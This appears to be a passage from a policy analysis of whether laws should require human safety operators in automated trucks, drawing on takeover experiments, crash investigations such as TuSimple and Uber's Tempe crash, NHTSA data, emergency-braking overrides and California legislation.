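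The experiments provide almost no evidence about the other terms. Researchers choose *f*, the failure rate, when they design the trials. They also usually decide when each takeover happens, so they learn little about *u*, the rate of needless or faulty interventions. The Los Angeles volunteers could take control whenever they liked and did so more often in heavy traffic, which suggests that *u* depends on traffic as well as on the system. The collision in Zhang's second experiment is relevant to *c*, the chance that such an intervention causes a crash, but Zhang staged the hazard, so one in 22 is not an estimate of *c*.

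These experiments also cover only some of the roles a law could require. They most closely match the Level 3 role, and none tested a stop button or a remote supervisor.

To estimate *p* better for safety operators, researchers would need to run long, dull drives with a single unannounced failure near the end. Each driver could provide only one result, because after the first surprise they would expect another. If *p* were actually 60%, measuring it to within seven percentage points would take about 200 drivers. At six hours per drive, they would spend 1,200 hours in a simulator. That would be expensive for a university, but it is little driving compared with the millions of supervised miles that developers have already driven.

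## Crashes and road data from supervised automation

Supervised driving on public roads provides more realistic evidence than takeover experiments. Investigators have documented a few crashes in detail, but the crashes that operators prevented mostly go unreported.

### The TuSimple crash

On April 6, 2022, a TuSimple test truck was driving at about 65 mph on Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona, with a safety driver and a test engineer aboard. They tried to switch on the automated driving system, but nobody had properly rebooted its computer. The system carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old, according to an internal company account described in Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022). At 65 mph, the truck would have travelled 2.7 miles since the command was issued.

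The truck swerved left across a lane of traffic. The safety driver steered back right, but the front left corner hit the concrete barrier. The impact scuffed a tyre and damaged a radar unit, but nobody was hurt.

The driver had very little time to react. If the truck had accelerated sideways at 3 m/s² (an illustrative figure), it would have crossed a 3.7 m lane in about 1.6 seconds. After practising, truck drivers on the German test track took an average of 0.84 seconds to respond to a jerk of the steering. The TuSimple driver had just tried to engage the system, so they were probably alert and close to the wheel. An operator several hours into an uneventful trip might have reacted too late.

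In a filing quoted in The Verge's *TuSimple reportedly tried to pass off a self-driving truck crash* (2022), TuSimple told NHTSA that the crash was "a failed attempt to engage the system as a result of human error". Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University called that explanation misleading. They said that a safety driver should never be able to engage a system that isn't working properly, that a truck shouldn't execute commands even a couple of hundredths of a second old, and that the system should never allow such a sharp turn at 65 mph.

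TuSimple grounded its fleet and added checks that stop anyone from engaging the system before it is fully working. It later acknowledged that its computer system and the safety driver shared responsibility for the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash*. FMCSA closed its investigation without a penalty, and TuSimple said NHTSA had declined to open one. FMCSA had called its inquiry a "safety compliance investigation", so closing it was not a finding that the design was safe.

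The design was mostly to blame. The people in the cab made a mistake that someone was bound to make eventually, and any one of the three missing safeguards would probably have made it harmless. The driver then made the crash less severe. A driverless truck would not normally engage its system at 65 mph, so this exact sequence needed a human aboard. But a system that executes old commands might also execute them after its computer restarts by itself, with nobody aboard to correct the steering.

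A separate allegation matters more for override laws. Jalopnik's *Autonomous Truck Developer Under Federal Investigation After Highway Crash Prompts Safety Issues* cites unnamed people who said safety drivers had complained that turning the steering wheel didn't always switch the system off, and that managers dismissed their concerns. TuSimple replied that it reviews employees' concerns. If the complaints were accurate, the operators could not rely on steering, the most instinctive way to take control.

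TuSimple also said this was the first road incident it was responsible for in 7.2 million miles of testing. Human truckers would have caused about six crashes over that distance at the rate assumed earlier for crashes that trucks set off (0.84 per million miles). If the rate on easy freeway routes is half that, they would have caused three on average, and one or none about 20% of the time. If TuSimple attributed its crashes fairly, this is moderate evidence that its trucks and operators together did at least as well as ordinary truckers, but it doesn't show how much the operators contributed.

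### The death in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car was a modified Volvo with one operator aboard, and the automated system had been driving for about 19 minutes. NTSB, the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and its cameras:

| Time before impact | Automated system | Operator |
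|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | Driving at about 45 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Detects Herzberg, but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.6 to 1.2 s | Also classifies her as an unknown object and a cyclist, and fails to predict her path | Still looking down |
| 1.2 s | Determines that a collision is imminent, but does not brake hard | Still looking down |
| About 1 s | | Looks up |
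| 0.02 s | | Starts to steer left |
| Impact | Travelling at 39 mph | |

The operator had been streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. At 45 mph, a driver who takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 7.5 m/s² stops in about 67 m. The car's sensors first detected Herzberg from more than 100 m away, although in the dark a person might have noticed her later than the sensors did.

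Uber had also removed several safeguards. Its system did not use emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable. If the car had braked at 7.5 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact, with a 0.3-second delay for the brakes to take effect, it would have hit Herzberg at under 20 mph instead of 39. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, which avoided the crash in 17 of 20 simulations run by Volvo, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019). Volvo had an interest in that result, but the simulations tested a system already installed in the car.

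Uber had earlier reduced the crew from two operators to one. It could check on operators by reviewing recordings, but rarely did.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects to that ranking, arguing that 72 routine trips around the test route made a loss of vigilance inevitable. That is a persuasive explanation for drifting attention, but a less persuasive one for the operator watching a television show. Still, blaming the operator does little to prevent the next crash, because Uber had relied on a human to replace automatic braking and done little to make sure that person was watching the road.

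After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, monitored operators' attention in real time, and made Volvo's emergency braking available while Uber's system was driving. These changes would help even when an operator's attention lapses, unlike a rule that only requires someone in the driver's seat.

### Crashes that other drivers started

In May 2022, a Waymo truck was in the right-hand lane of Interstate 45 near Ennis, Texas, when a passing tractor-trailer moved into its lane. According to *Behind the scenes of Waymo's worst automated truck crash*, the Waymo truck's operator told police that the other truck kept coming and forced hers off the road. She went to hospital with injuries that Waymo described as moderate.

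A supervisor has few good options in that situation. Braking may let the other truck pass, but steering away means leaving the road. If the cab had been empty, nobody in the Waymo truck could have been hurt. After the other driver fled, the operator told the police what had happened, though the truck's cameras could provide much of the same evidence.

Aurora's *Detecting and responding to a sideswipe* describes a similar collision between Fort Worth and El Paso. The Aurora Driver detected a vehicle drifting towards the truck and planned to move onto the shoulder. The vehicle kept coming, at more than 65 mph, and hit the left side of the trailer. The operator then took control, slowed down and pulled over.

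This takeover may have prevented a second collision, but it came too late to prevent the first. Aurora says that if nobody had been aboard, its system would have pulled over and a remote employee would have called the emergency services. That is plausible, since the system has to make safe stops after other faults. But because the operator took over, the crash did not test whether the system could stop safely with a damaged trailer.

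### Crashes that operators prevented

A list of crashes makes operators look less useful than they are, because it leaves out their successes. Waymo's simulations of its 2019 driving around Phoenix, described earlier, give a rough estimate of *p*, the chance that the operator prevents a crash when the system fails. Operators prevented 27 contacts, and the cars had 19 actual ones, 13 of which happened when another vehicle hit them from behind. Suppose an operator could have prevented none of those 13 but all of the other six. Then

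*p* = 27 / (27 + 6) ≈ 82%

That is much better than the 60% and 30% in the invented truck examples, though these operators drove more slowly and probably intervened more often than a long-haul truck operator would. If half of the 27 would have ended harmlessly anyway, *p* falls to about 69%. No truck developer appears to have published a comparable count.

### NHTSA's analysis of supervised crashes

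The Standing General Order files, which include crashes up to 30 seconds after the system disengages, are the largest public dataset. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026), a presentation for NHTSA, covers 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. Only 37 involved heavy vehicles, and the detailed results are limited to the 1,437 that involved light vehicles.

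The yearly percentages imply that about 400 of the light vehicles had a safety driver. The system was still on at impact in about two-thirds of these crashes, and the driver had deliberately switched it off in a little over a fifth. In the rest it was off for some other reason. Operators could not have prevented every crash that happened with the system on, because they can do little when another car hits their stationary vehicle from behind.

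Sideswipes between vehicles going the same way show a striking difference:

| Control of the automated vehicle | Sideswipes | Automated vehicle hit the other | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety driver | 242 | 8 | 3% |
| Safety driver aboard, system on at impact | 30 | 1 | 3% |
| Safety driver had deliberately switched it off | 24 | 8 | 33% |
| Safety driver aboard, system not engaged | 7 | 1 | 14% |

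After a deliberate takeover, the automated vehicle was about ten times as likely to be the one that hit the other vehicle. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of these drivers may have swerved away from one hazard into a vehicle alongside, as the theory of hurried takeovers predicts.

But ordinary human driving could also explain much of the difference. A driver might take over to leave a parking space and scrape another car 20 seconds later. Crashes with parked vehicles fit this explanation, making up 6 of the 17 single-vehicle frontal crashes in which the system was off at impact, but only 6 of the 127 in which it was on. Drivers also choose when to take over, so the crashes with the system off may have started from more dangerous situations.

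In one report, an operator took over because a car was reversing towards the automated vehicle. The operator backed away, but the car kept coming and hit the front of the vehicle. The takeover probably didn't cause the crash.

Espeland makes no safety claims from these data. They don't include the number of takeovers or crashes prevented, so they can't show whether taking over raises or lowers the risk. They do give regulators reason to read the individual reports of sideswipes after takeovers, because the same mistake with a 53-foot trailer could be much more serious.

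### Waymo's supervised and driverless crashes

The IIHS study of robotaxi crashes provides a different comparison. Teoh and colleagues judged whether the automated vehicle was, or may have been, the main contributor to each police-reportable crash. Subtracting the driverless crashes from Waymo's totals gives the supervised column:

| Waymo's police-reportable crashes | Driverless | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
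| Total | 64 | 25 |
| Waymo vehicle hit the other party | 11 (17%) | 1 (4%) |
| Waymo vehicle was or may have been the main contributor | 10 (16%) | 0 |

If supervision made no difference to who contributed to a crash, there would be only about a 3% chance of all ten cases in the last row falling in the driverless column. We would expect this pattern if operators prevented many of the crashes their cars would have caused, leaving mostly crashes caused by other people.

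However, the same pattern could appear if other drivers hit the supervised cars unusually often. A test car that brakes unpredictably might be rear-ended more often, which would reduce the share of its crashes that it caused without making it safer. Crash rates would help separate these explanations, but Waymo doesn't publish its supervised mileage.

How Waymo's supervised cars compare with driverless ones depends heavily on the missing mileage. They would match the driverless rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles if they had driven about 19.5 million miles. Their rate would be about twice that if they had driven 10 million miles, and about half if they had driven 40 million.

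These results are also compatible with the sideswipe data, because Teoh and colleagues excluded minor scrapes, while NHTSA's analysis included many. Operators could prevent most serious crashes and still cause some minor ones when they take the wheel.

### Takeovers in ordinary driving

Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 video clips of takeovers from 364 drivers using Level 2 systems in everyday driving, and analysed 6,206 in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car. The danger often increased just after the system disengaged. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision was shortest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

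That delay doesn't mean the drivers caused the danger. In 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had started to act before the system disengaged. A car takes time to slow down, so the gap can keep closing even after the driver responds correctly. In about three-quarters of cases where the car was closing on the vehicle ahead, the conflict ended within five seconds.

The study also offers some evidence that people take over for good reasons. Wang and Zhou modelled how drivers brake after a takeover, then used the model to estimate how a person would have driven in the seconds before the takeover. Drivers were more likely to take over when the system closed the gap to the vehicle ahead faster than the model predicted a person would. In one case, a factory-fitted system barely slowed as it approached another car, and the driver then braked sharply. But accounting for the excess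 closing speed only slightly improved predictions of who would take over, so many takeovers probably had other causes.

These vehicles were cars, and the same situations could be more severe in a truck. In 17% of the cases where the gap was closing rapidly, peak braking exceeded 5 m/s². The loaded truck in the stopping-distance example can brake at only 4.5 m/s², so its driver would have to start braking earlier. At 65 mph, the truck travels 35 m in 1.2 seconds.

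The clips can't show how many crashes human supervision prevents, because nobody knows what the systems would have done if the drivers hadn't intervened. Frequent interventions by users of Level 2 systems are also weak evidence that a Level 4 truck needs a driver.

### Why supervised and driverless rates are hard to compare

Supervised and driverless crash rates would not be directly comparable even with complete mileage data, because supervised vehicles often run newer software and drive on less familiar roads. If driverless vehicles crash less, their easier assignments may be the reason.

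Invented crash rates per million miles show how misleading the raw comparison can be:

| | Easy roads | Hard roads | Share of miles on hard roads | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without an operator | 1.0 | 5.0 | 10% | 1.4 |
| With an operator | 0.8 | 4.0 | 80% | 3.4 |

The operator prevents a fifth of crashes on both kinds of road, yet the supervised fleet appears more than twice as dangerous as the driverless one. The bias can also favor the supervised fleet, for example if a company puts operators on quiet routes for a demonstration or sends its driverless fleet into heavier traffic as it expands.

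NHTSA's data reflect the different uses of driverless and supervised vehicles. Among same-direction sideswipes with the system on, 24% of driverless vehicles were picking up passengers, compared with none of the supervised ones. The supervised vehicles were going straight ahead in 48% of cases, compared with 18% for driverless ones. Much of the driverless fleet was running a taxi service, which has its own kinds of crashes, such as when a passenger opens a door into traffic.

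A better test would use the same trucks, software and routes, and choose at random which trips carried an operator. If trucks without operators had 1.5 police-reportable crashes per million miles, a trial would need about 31 million miles in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% reduction in crashes. Detecting a 20% reduction would take about 235 million miles in each group, or more than ten years of driving by a 200-truck fleet. Regulators could get an earlier answer by also comparing near misses, if near misses predict crashes in both groups.

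### Overriding emergency braking

Truck drivers already have a legal right to override one kind of automation, automatic emergency braking. The system uses radar, sometimes with a camera, to detect a vehicle ahead. It warns the driver and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. The human drives, and the system acts as the backup.

Part of the reason is the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to be in control of their vehicles at all times, according to *Notbrems-Assistenzsysteme für Nutzkraftwagen* (Petersen, 2016), a German paper on emergency braking in commercial vehicles. European and UN rules therefore required trucks to let drivers interrupt the braking. Depending on the truck, drivers could do so by steering, signalling a turn, pressing the brake or pushing the accelerator to the floor.

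As of 2020, the UN rule for trucks, Regulation 131, placed no restrictions on this override, according to *Lkw-Notbremsassistenzsysteme* (Seiniger, Heinl and colleagues, 2020), a study for Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute. Drivers could also switch the whole system off until they next started the engine.

The override can cancel emergency braking when it is most needed. Emergency braking is supposed to start only when the truck can no longer steer around the obstacle, so if the system has identified the obstacle correctly, cancelling the braking will almost always make the crash worse. Petersen warns that a driver startled by the alarm while looking at a phone may stamp on the accelerator instead of the brake.

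No one knows how often drivers override automatic braking or switch it off before a crash. Police officers and journalists have described such crashes, but Petersen notes that official crash statistics provide no reliable count. Seiniger and colleagues knew of only one crash in which the driver overrode the braking. The driver had floored the accelerator, and they thought this was deliberate but mistaken. One known case is weak evidence that overrides are rare, because investigators may not have looked for others.

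Studies of the braking systems themselves are more informative. *Einfluss von Notbremssystemen auf die Entwicklung von Lkw-Auffahrunfällen auf Bundesautobahnen* (Straßgütl and Sander, 2021) compared crashes on German motorways before and after the systems became compulsory, using vehicles and crash types that the rule didn't affect to account for other trends. Emergency braking cut rear-end crashes caused by equipped trucks and buses by 37%.

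Overrides might explain some of the remaining crashes, but so might the systems' technical limits. Petersen reviewed 46 fatal or serious-injury rear-end crashes that heavy trucks caused in congested traffic in Lower Saxony in 2015. Systems that only met the stricter standard then being introduced would have prevented about 30% of them, while the best systems available would have prevented almost 90%. The measured 37% falls between those figures. Many trucks in the later study probably had systems weaker than the best available, so technical limits alone could account for a large part of the shortfall.

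The main argument for keeping the override is that sensors make mistakes. Seiniger and colleagues consider the override essential because a truck that brakes hard for no reason endangers the traffic behind it. They drove a truck with one of the most advanced systems of the time and still got false warnings. But none occurred in undisturbed motorway driving outside roadworks, which suggests that drivers need the override least on the open motorways where rear-end crashes are so severe.

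Earlier research reviewed by Seiniger and colleagues found that drivers often press the accelerator slightly and unintentionally during automatic braking. A well-designed system can distinguish this from a deliberate override by measuring how fast, how far and how long the driver presses the pedal. This takes about 0.8 seconds on average, during which a truck at 80 km/h would travel up to 18 m. A faster response would help drivers cancel false braking but make accidental overrides more likely.

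Tighter European Union rules let drivers of vehicles first registered from July 2022 switch off the emergency braking system only through a sequence of actions, according to *Position zum Notbremsassistenten in Lkw und Busse* (2021), a position paper from the German motoring association ADAC. This makes the system harder to disable by accident or out of habit, but a driver might still cancel the braking in an emergency. Petersen recommends that only deliberate actions should interrupt the braking, and that an interruption shouldn't end it altogether.

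## Laws on human drivers in automated trucks and the safety arguments about them

Emergency braking rules are written for trucks with a human driver, but lawmakers regulating automated trucks must first decide whether anyone has to be aboard. US federal rules require a licensed driver in trucks up to Level 3 but don't require anyone in a Level 4 truck, so states have had to decide whether to require someone.

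Texas has allowed vehicles without a human driver since 2017. Under a 2025 law, Senate Bill 2807, companies that run them commercially need authorization from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can suspend it if the vehicles endanger the public. California banned heavy automated vehicles altogether until April 2026. It now allows them in stages, and the first stage requires a safety operator.

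### Current rules for each kind of human control

California requires a safety operator only during the first stage of testing. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles requires this person to sit in the driver's seat, supervise the truck and be able to take physical control immediately. Its rules don't specify a takeover time in seconds. The company must certify that the operator has held a licence for three years and has had no drunk-driving conviction in the past ten years. It must also match the operator's experience to the maturity of the system, which makes sense if supervision gets harder as failures get rarer.

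The Chinese transport ministry's guidelines of December 2023 state that automated trucks in commercial service should "in principle" carry a safety operator, while fully automated taxis may rely on remote operators in approved areas.

California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a "fallback-ready user" in the driver's seat of Level 3 vehicles in commercial use. This person must respond to takeover requests and to obvious failures. If the user of a Level 3 Mercedes car ignores a request, the car slows to a stop in its lane and turns on its hazard lights, according to the California Highway Patrol. If a truck did the same on a freeway, other drivers might hit it at 65 mph.

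Outside the United States, the main Level 3 standard is UN Regulation 157, which sets the ten-second minimum for takeovers. The driver can override the system by steering or braking. The regulation addresses the danger of a bad takeover by letting the system weaken or block that input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision.

California's vehicle code also requires an automated vehicle to let an operator take over with the brake, accelerator or steering wheel, according to LegalFix's *Section 38750*. Companies must certify that they comply before they deploy vehicles commercially, including vehicles with no one inside. So California already requires working override controls, but it doesn't require anyone to be there to use them. The deployment rules also provide for vehicles with no steering wheel or pedals, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement for controls.

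The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic has changed in a similar way. An amendment in force since 2016 accepts systems that meet UN technical rules, and other systems if the driver can override them or switch them off. In both cases, the vehicle must still have a driver. A further amendment, in force since July 2022, treats the requirement for a driver as met when an automated driving system complies with a country's own rules. It applies only inside that country, so it would not entitle a driverless truck approved in Germany to enter Austria. The United States is not a party to the convention.

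California distinguishes remote drivers from remote assistants. A remote driver of a heavy truck needs the right class of licence and must obey the rules on working hours and drug testing, while a remote assistant needs only an ordinary licence and the company's training. Both must be able to stop the truck in its current path, which on a freeway means in a traffic lane.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor" for each driverless vehicle. This person can switch the system off remotely and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes, but doesn't have to watch continuously or steer, so the role is closer to remote assistance than to remote driving. The vehicle must be able to reach a safe stop by itself.

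### Bills to require a person aboard

California's legislature has passed two bills to require a human in heavy automated trucks, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. The first, AB 316, passed by 105 votes to six, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). The Teamsters union, which represents many truck drivers, sponsored it. Safety+Health's *California governor vetoes bill banning driverless trucks* reports that the bill would also have stopped the state from considering driverless permits until 2029.

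Newsom (2023), in *AB 316 Veto Message*, called the bill unnecessary because the DMV could already regulate heavy automated vehicles and suspend their permits. Newsom (2024), in *AB 2286 Veto Message*, added that 35 jurisdictions already allowed testing of these vehicles and that California was the only state that actively prohibited them. Neither point is evidence about crashes. The 35 jurisdictions were willing to allow testing, but most had seen few such trucks, if any.

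| Measure | Human presence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 (2023) | Person aboard trucks over 10,000 pounds | Governor vetoed it in September 2023 |
| California AB 2286 (2024) | Safety operator aboard trucks over 10,000 pounds | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California AB 33 (2025) | Operator aboard commercial delivery vehicles | Passed the Assembly, then stalled in the Senate |
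| Colorado HB25-1122 (2025) | Licensed commercial driver aboard heavy trucks | Governor vetoed it in May 2025 |
| Kentucky HB 7 (2024) | Licensed driver in trucks over 62,000 pounds | Became law, with this requirement due to expire on July 31, 2026 |
| Federal bill by Representative Vince Fong (2025) | None at Levels 4 and 5 | Now part of the BUILD America 250 Act |

AB 33 passed the Assembly by 57 votes to 7, according to the Office of Cecilia Aguiar-Curry (2025), who wrote all three California bills. The last action listed in LegiScan's *CA AB33* is from September 2025, when a senator had the bill moved to the inactive file.

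The federal bill could make the state disputes largely irrelevant to long-haul freight, because a national right to run driverless trucks across state lines would probably override state mandates. The BUILD America 250 Act is a broader transport bill. If Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

AB 2286 would have required the DMV to evaluate the technology by 2030 or five years after testing began, whichever was later, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Assembly Bill 2286 (Aguiar-Curry, Cecilia), Autonomous Vehicles (Vetoed)* (2024). But the bill would also have weakened the evidence for that evaluation, because every automated truck in California would have had a safety operator during those years. The DMV would have learned how the trucks performed with operators, and would have needed simulations or data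 from Texas to judge how they might perform without them.

### California's staged permits

California requires staged testing rather than a permanent human operator. A company must drive 500,000 miles with a safety operator, then 500,000 miles without one, before it can apply to deploy driverless trucks commercially. In each stage, up to 400,000 of those miles may be driven in other states if the company submits the reports California requires.

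Little of the required driving must therefore happen in California. Ten trucks, each averaging 225,000 miles a year, would cover 100,000 miles in 16 days. Aurora already has millions of supervised miles and more than 400,000 driverless miles, so it could use its Texas record for most of both stages if the DMV accepts the reports. The DMV would also have to decide whether driverless miles count when an observer sat in the driver's seat.

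Testing must cover all the conditions in which the company plans to operate, but the mileage rule sets no minimum for each, so a company that planned to drive in fog could comply with very little testing in fog. The DMV can ask for more data and has considerable discretion. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the department must find no "unreasonable risk" before it allows deployment, and that the rules don't define the term. Each applicant must also submit a safety case, which the DMV may send to outside experts. This partly provides the independent review that Aurora's own process lacks.

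The final rules allow heavy trucks on more roads than the draft did. Newsom's 2024 message described a draft that kept them to roads with speed limits of at least 50 mph. The adopted version excludes only local roads with limits of 25 mph or less, and it allows even those when they are on a direct route between depots and similar sites. This lets trucks drive between customers' facilities without a human shuttling the trailer to the freeway, but it also brings them closer to pedestrians and junctions. The rules still exclude oversize loads, placarded hazardous materials and bulk liquids carried in tankers.

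Aurora and Kodiak received the first testing permits in August 2026. Popa reports that Kodiak had a handful of trucks running by mid-August, mostly around its Mountain View office.

### The Teamsters' lawsuit

Days before the DMV issued those permits, the union's California branch asked a state court in Alameda County to repeal the rules. Teamsters California (2026) described the suit as an effort to protect the public from dangerous trucks. The legal argument is mostly procedural. Popa reports that the union accuses the DMV of avoiding a required economic impact study and failing to properly weigh the risk to other road users.

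The petition also calls the rules "an existential threat" to hundreds of thousands of union jobs, according to *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026). Critics have mostly responded to the economic side of the case. *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026), a commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the union's course "obstructionist".

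A court can reject a rule for poor procedure without judging whether the trucks are safe, so a win for the union would not show that driverless trucks are unsafe. A win could also restrict the trucks more than the bills the union supported. If the court struck down the new rules and the old ones came back, California would again ban heavy automated trucks, even with a safety operator aboard.

### Safety arguments for requiring a human

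Supporters argue first that the technology is unproven. The findings in AB 33, which LegiPlex reproduces, include a warning about "complex algorithms that can be prone to unforeseen errors and failures". The road record supports their caution, since a few hundred thousand driverless miles are too few to rule out a crash rate several times that of human drivers, and Waymo's repeated freeway errors show that a well-tested system can still have a dangerous flaw.

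A mandate helps only if the human prevents more harm than they cause. This seems likely for immature systems, as Waymo's 2019 record around Phoenix suggests. That supports requiring a safety operator during testing, but it gives much less support to a permanent rule, because an operator who almost never has to act would probably do worse.

Assemblyman Tom Lackey, a Republican who backed AB 316, defended it in the California Globe by pointing to emergencies: "When surprises happen, physics is not your friend." A heavy truck does leave little margin for error, but a human operator needs about a second to react even when prepared. The operator has a real chance of responding in time to a hazard visible ten seconds ahead, but almost no chance with a sudden swerve.

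The argument is stronger for breakdowns, when the truck has stopped and the human has time to act. A licensed driver could move the truck out of a traffic lane, warn other drivers or talk to the police. An amber beacon, which federal regulators now accept in place of warning triangles, can only warn other drivers.

The value of this depends on how often driverless trucks get stuck. California's rules should help measure that, because they require companies to report every "vehicle immobilization", meaning a stop in an active lane after which a person has to retrieve or drive the vehicle. One such stop per million miles might justify a roadside crew on call. One every 10,000 miles would mean about 22 a year for each truck, a good reason to keep a driver aboard or take the truck off the road.

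Accountability is a less convincing reason to require a human driver. Supporters say that automation companies should answer to the public, and Aguiar-Curry's office calls for "transparent data" on how the vehicles perform. Putting a person in the cab doesn't provide that data, and may draw blame away from the company. After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

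California can hold companies responsible when a vehicle has no driver. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when an automated vehicle appears to break a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington. Companies must carry $5 million in insurance or equivalent cover to test automated vehicles, and deployed vehicles must store sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision. Investigators would learn more from those recordings than from the memory of a driver who may not have been watching.

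### Safety arguments against a mandate

The best safety argument against a mandate is that the human may cause crashes, but opponents of the California bills rarely seem to have used it. The Los Angeles Times reported that they focused on business growth and technological progress. CalChamber Alert's *Governor Vetoes CalChamber-Opposed Autonomous Vehicles Bill* (2023), a business group's account, objects to an "arbitrary date" and to bypassing the regulator. Newsom also didn't suggest in his messages that a person aboard would make a truck more dangerous.

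Research gives that concern some support. The sideswipes after takeovers in NHTSA's data are consistent with it but don't prove it, and nobody has published a rate of harmful takeovers for trucks. Some operators will probably cause crashes, but there is no good evidence yet that they cause more than they prevent.

Opponents of a mandate also argue that human operators can't stay attentive. Inattention would make a mandate less useful, but it wouldn't make it harmful unless companies relied on inattentive operators and released worse systems as a result.

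A third argument is that a mandate delays a technology that could save lives. The size of this cost depends on the number of trucks. Suppose human truckers on freeways are involved in crashes that kill about one person per 100 million miles, close to the middle estimate given earlier, and that driverless trucks would halve that:

| Trucks kept off the road | Miles per year | Deaths at the human rate | Lives lost to a five-year delay |
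|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 45 million | 0.45 a year | about 1 |
| 10,000 | 2.25 billion | 22.5 a year | about 56 |

If driverless trucks were instead 50% more dangerous than human-driven ones, the same delay would save the same number of lives. So a short mandate while fleets are small has little effect on deaths either way. A long one would lead to many avoidable deaths if the trucks prove safer, which is a reason to give any mandate an end date or tie it to evidence.

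The table also overstates the loss, because a mandate doesn't ban automation. A carrier could run the same trucks with an operator and keep much of whatever safety benefit they bring. But it would have less reason to buy them, since it would still be paying a driver.

### Jobs and costs

Estimates of the jobs at stake vary widely. A Carscoops headline gives 200,000 (*Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs*, 2026), while *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026) puts the union's figure at around 400,000. In 2023 the head of the California Labor Federation estimated 250,000, according to Fortune (2023). The president of the American Trucking Associations, however, has told Congress that automated trucks will not displace drivers, according to Transport Topics' *California Gov. Newsom Again Vetoes Autonomous Truck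 Bill*.

That last claim is hard to believe as a general forecast, since carriers want the trucks in large part to avoid paying drivers. It could be true for some years if fleets grow slowly and most of the affected drivers are retiring anyway.

Working hours matter as much as wages. Federal rules let a trucker drive for 11 hours before taking ten hours off, enough to cover at most 715 miles at 65 mph. At the same speed, a driverless truck running 20 hours a day would cover 1,300 miles. A law requiring a safety operator would hold the truck to the operator's limit unless the carrier paid for a second operator. Companies therefore have a strong financial reason to oppose a mandate, just as the union has a strong reason to support one.

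Protecting jobs is a legitimate aim of policy, but it calls for a different kind of law from preventing crashes. Almost any rule that puts a paid person in the cab will keep drivers employed, whether or not they watch the road. To prevent crashes, the law has to specify what that person does. Newsom tried to separate the two questions in 2023 by ordering the state's labour agency to develop recommendations on employment while the DMV dealt with safety.

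### Why a person in the driver's seat may not be an override

A person can sit in the driver's seat of an automated truck without being responsible for driving it. In 2025, for example, Aurora put an observer in the driver's seat because PACCAR asked for one. Texas law didn't require it, and the observer had no duty to drive.

A loosely worded mandate could produce the same arrangement. In his message, Newsom described AB 2286 as requiring a safety operator "physically present in the vehicle". An inspector looking into the cab can see that someone is present, but not whether that person is supervising. California's testing rule is stricter because it requires the person to sit in the driver's seat and gives them the task of supervising.

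An observer might combine the drawbacks of both approaches, because someone with no duty to watch is less likely to notice a hazard in time but may still grab the wheel in fright. PACCAR's request may have been a sensible precaution for other reasons, since an observer can report an odd vibration or help after a breakdown. But the request is not evidence that putting a person in the seat reduces crashes.

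### Alternatives to a permanent mandate

Staged permits require a safety operator when one is most likely to help. They are weakest at the point when the operator leaves, because the safety record from the first 500,000 miles reflects the truck and the operator together. That record could look good even if the truck made mistakes that the operator corrected. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring companies to simulate what would have happened without each takeover, as Waymo did, and by having an independent party check the results.

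The DMV can also restrict a fleet's size, its speed, and where and in what weather it drives, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Ten trucks would drive about 2.25 million miles a year. At human drivers' rate, they would have 0.03 fatal crashes a year, and at five times that rate, about 0.17. A small fleet limits the damage from a mistake that testing missed, but it takes longer to gather evidence.

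Attention monitoring would make a safety operator more useful. A camera that detects a phone or closed eyes would probably have detected the Tempe operator's inattention. But it can't detect whether someone looking at the road is thinking about it, and it doesn't make a takeover safer. Operators could also start ignoring the alerts if too many are false. Requiring monitoring makes sense during supervised testing, when an operator is aboard anyway, but it is a poor reason to keep operators aboard permanently.

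Another option is to let people take control only when the truck is stationary or barely moving. At 5 mph, a truck travels just over 2 metres during one second of hesitation and has less than 1% of the energy it has at 65 mph, so a clumsy takeover is unlikely to kill anyone. California already has a similar rule for emergencies. If a vehicle has an on-board override that lets someone move it, the company must give police and firefighters access, according to FindLaw. A 2026 bill described in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* would extend access to trained local technicians, who could steer, brake and move a vehicle by hand.

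This would deal with most breakdowns and roadside emergencies, where a human is most useful, but it would not help when a moving truck is about to hit something. It also creates a security problem, because a thief may also be able to use a control that any firefighter can use. A firefighter who can drive a fire engine may not know how to move a loaded tractor-trailer with damaged brakes.

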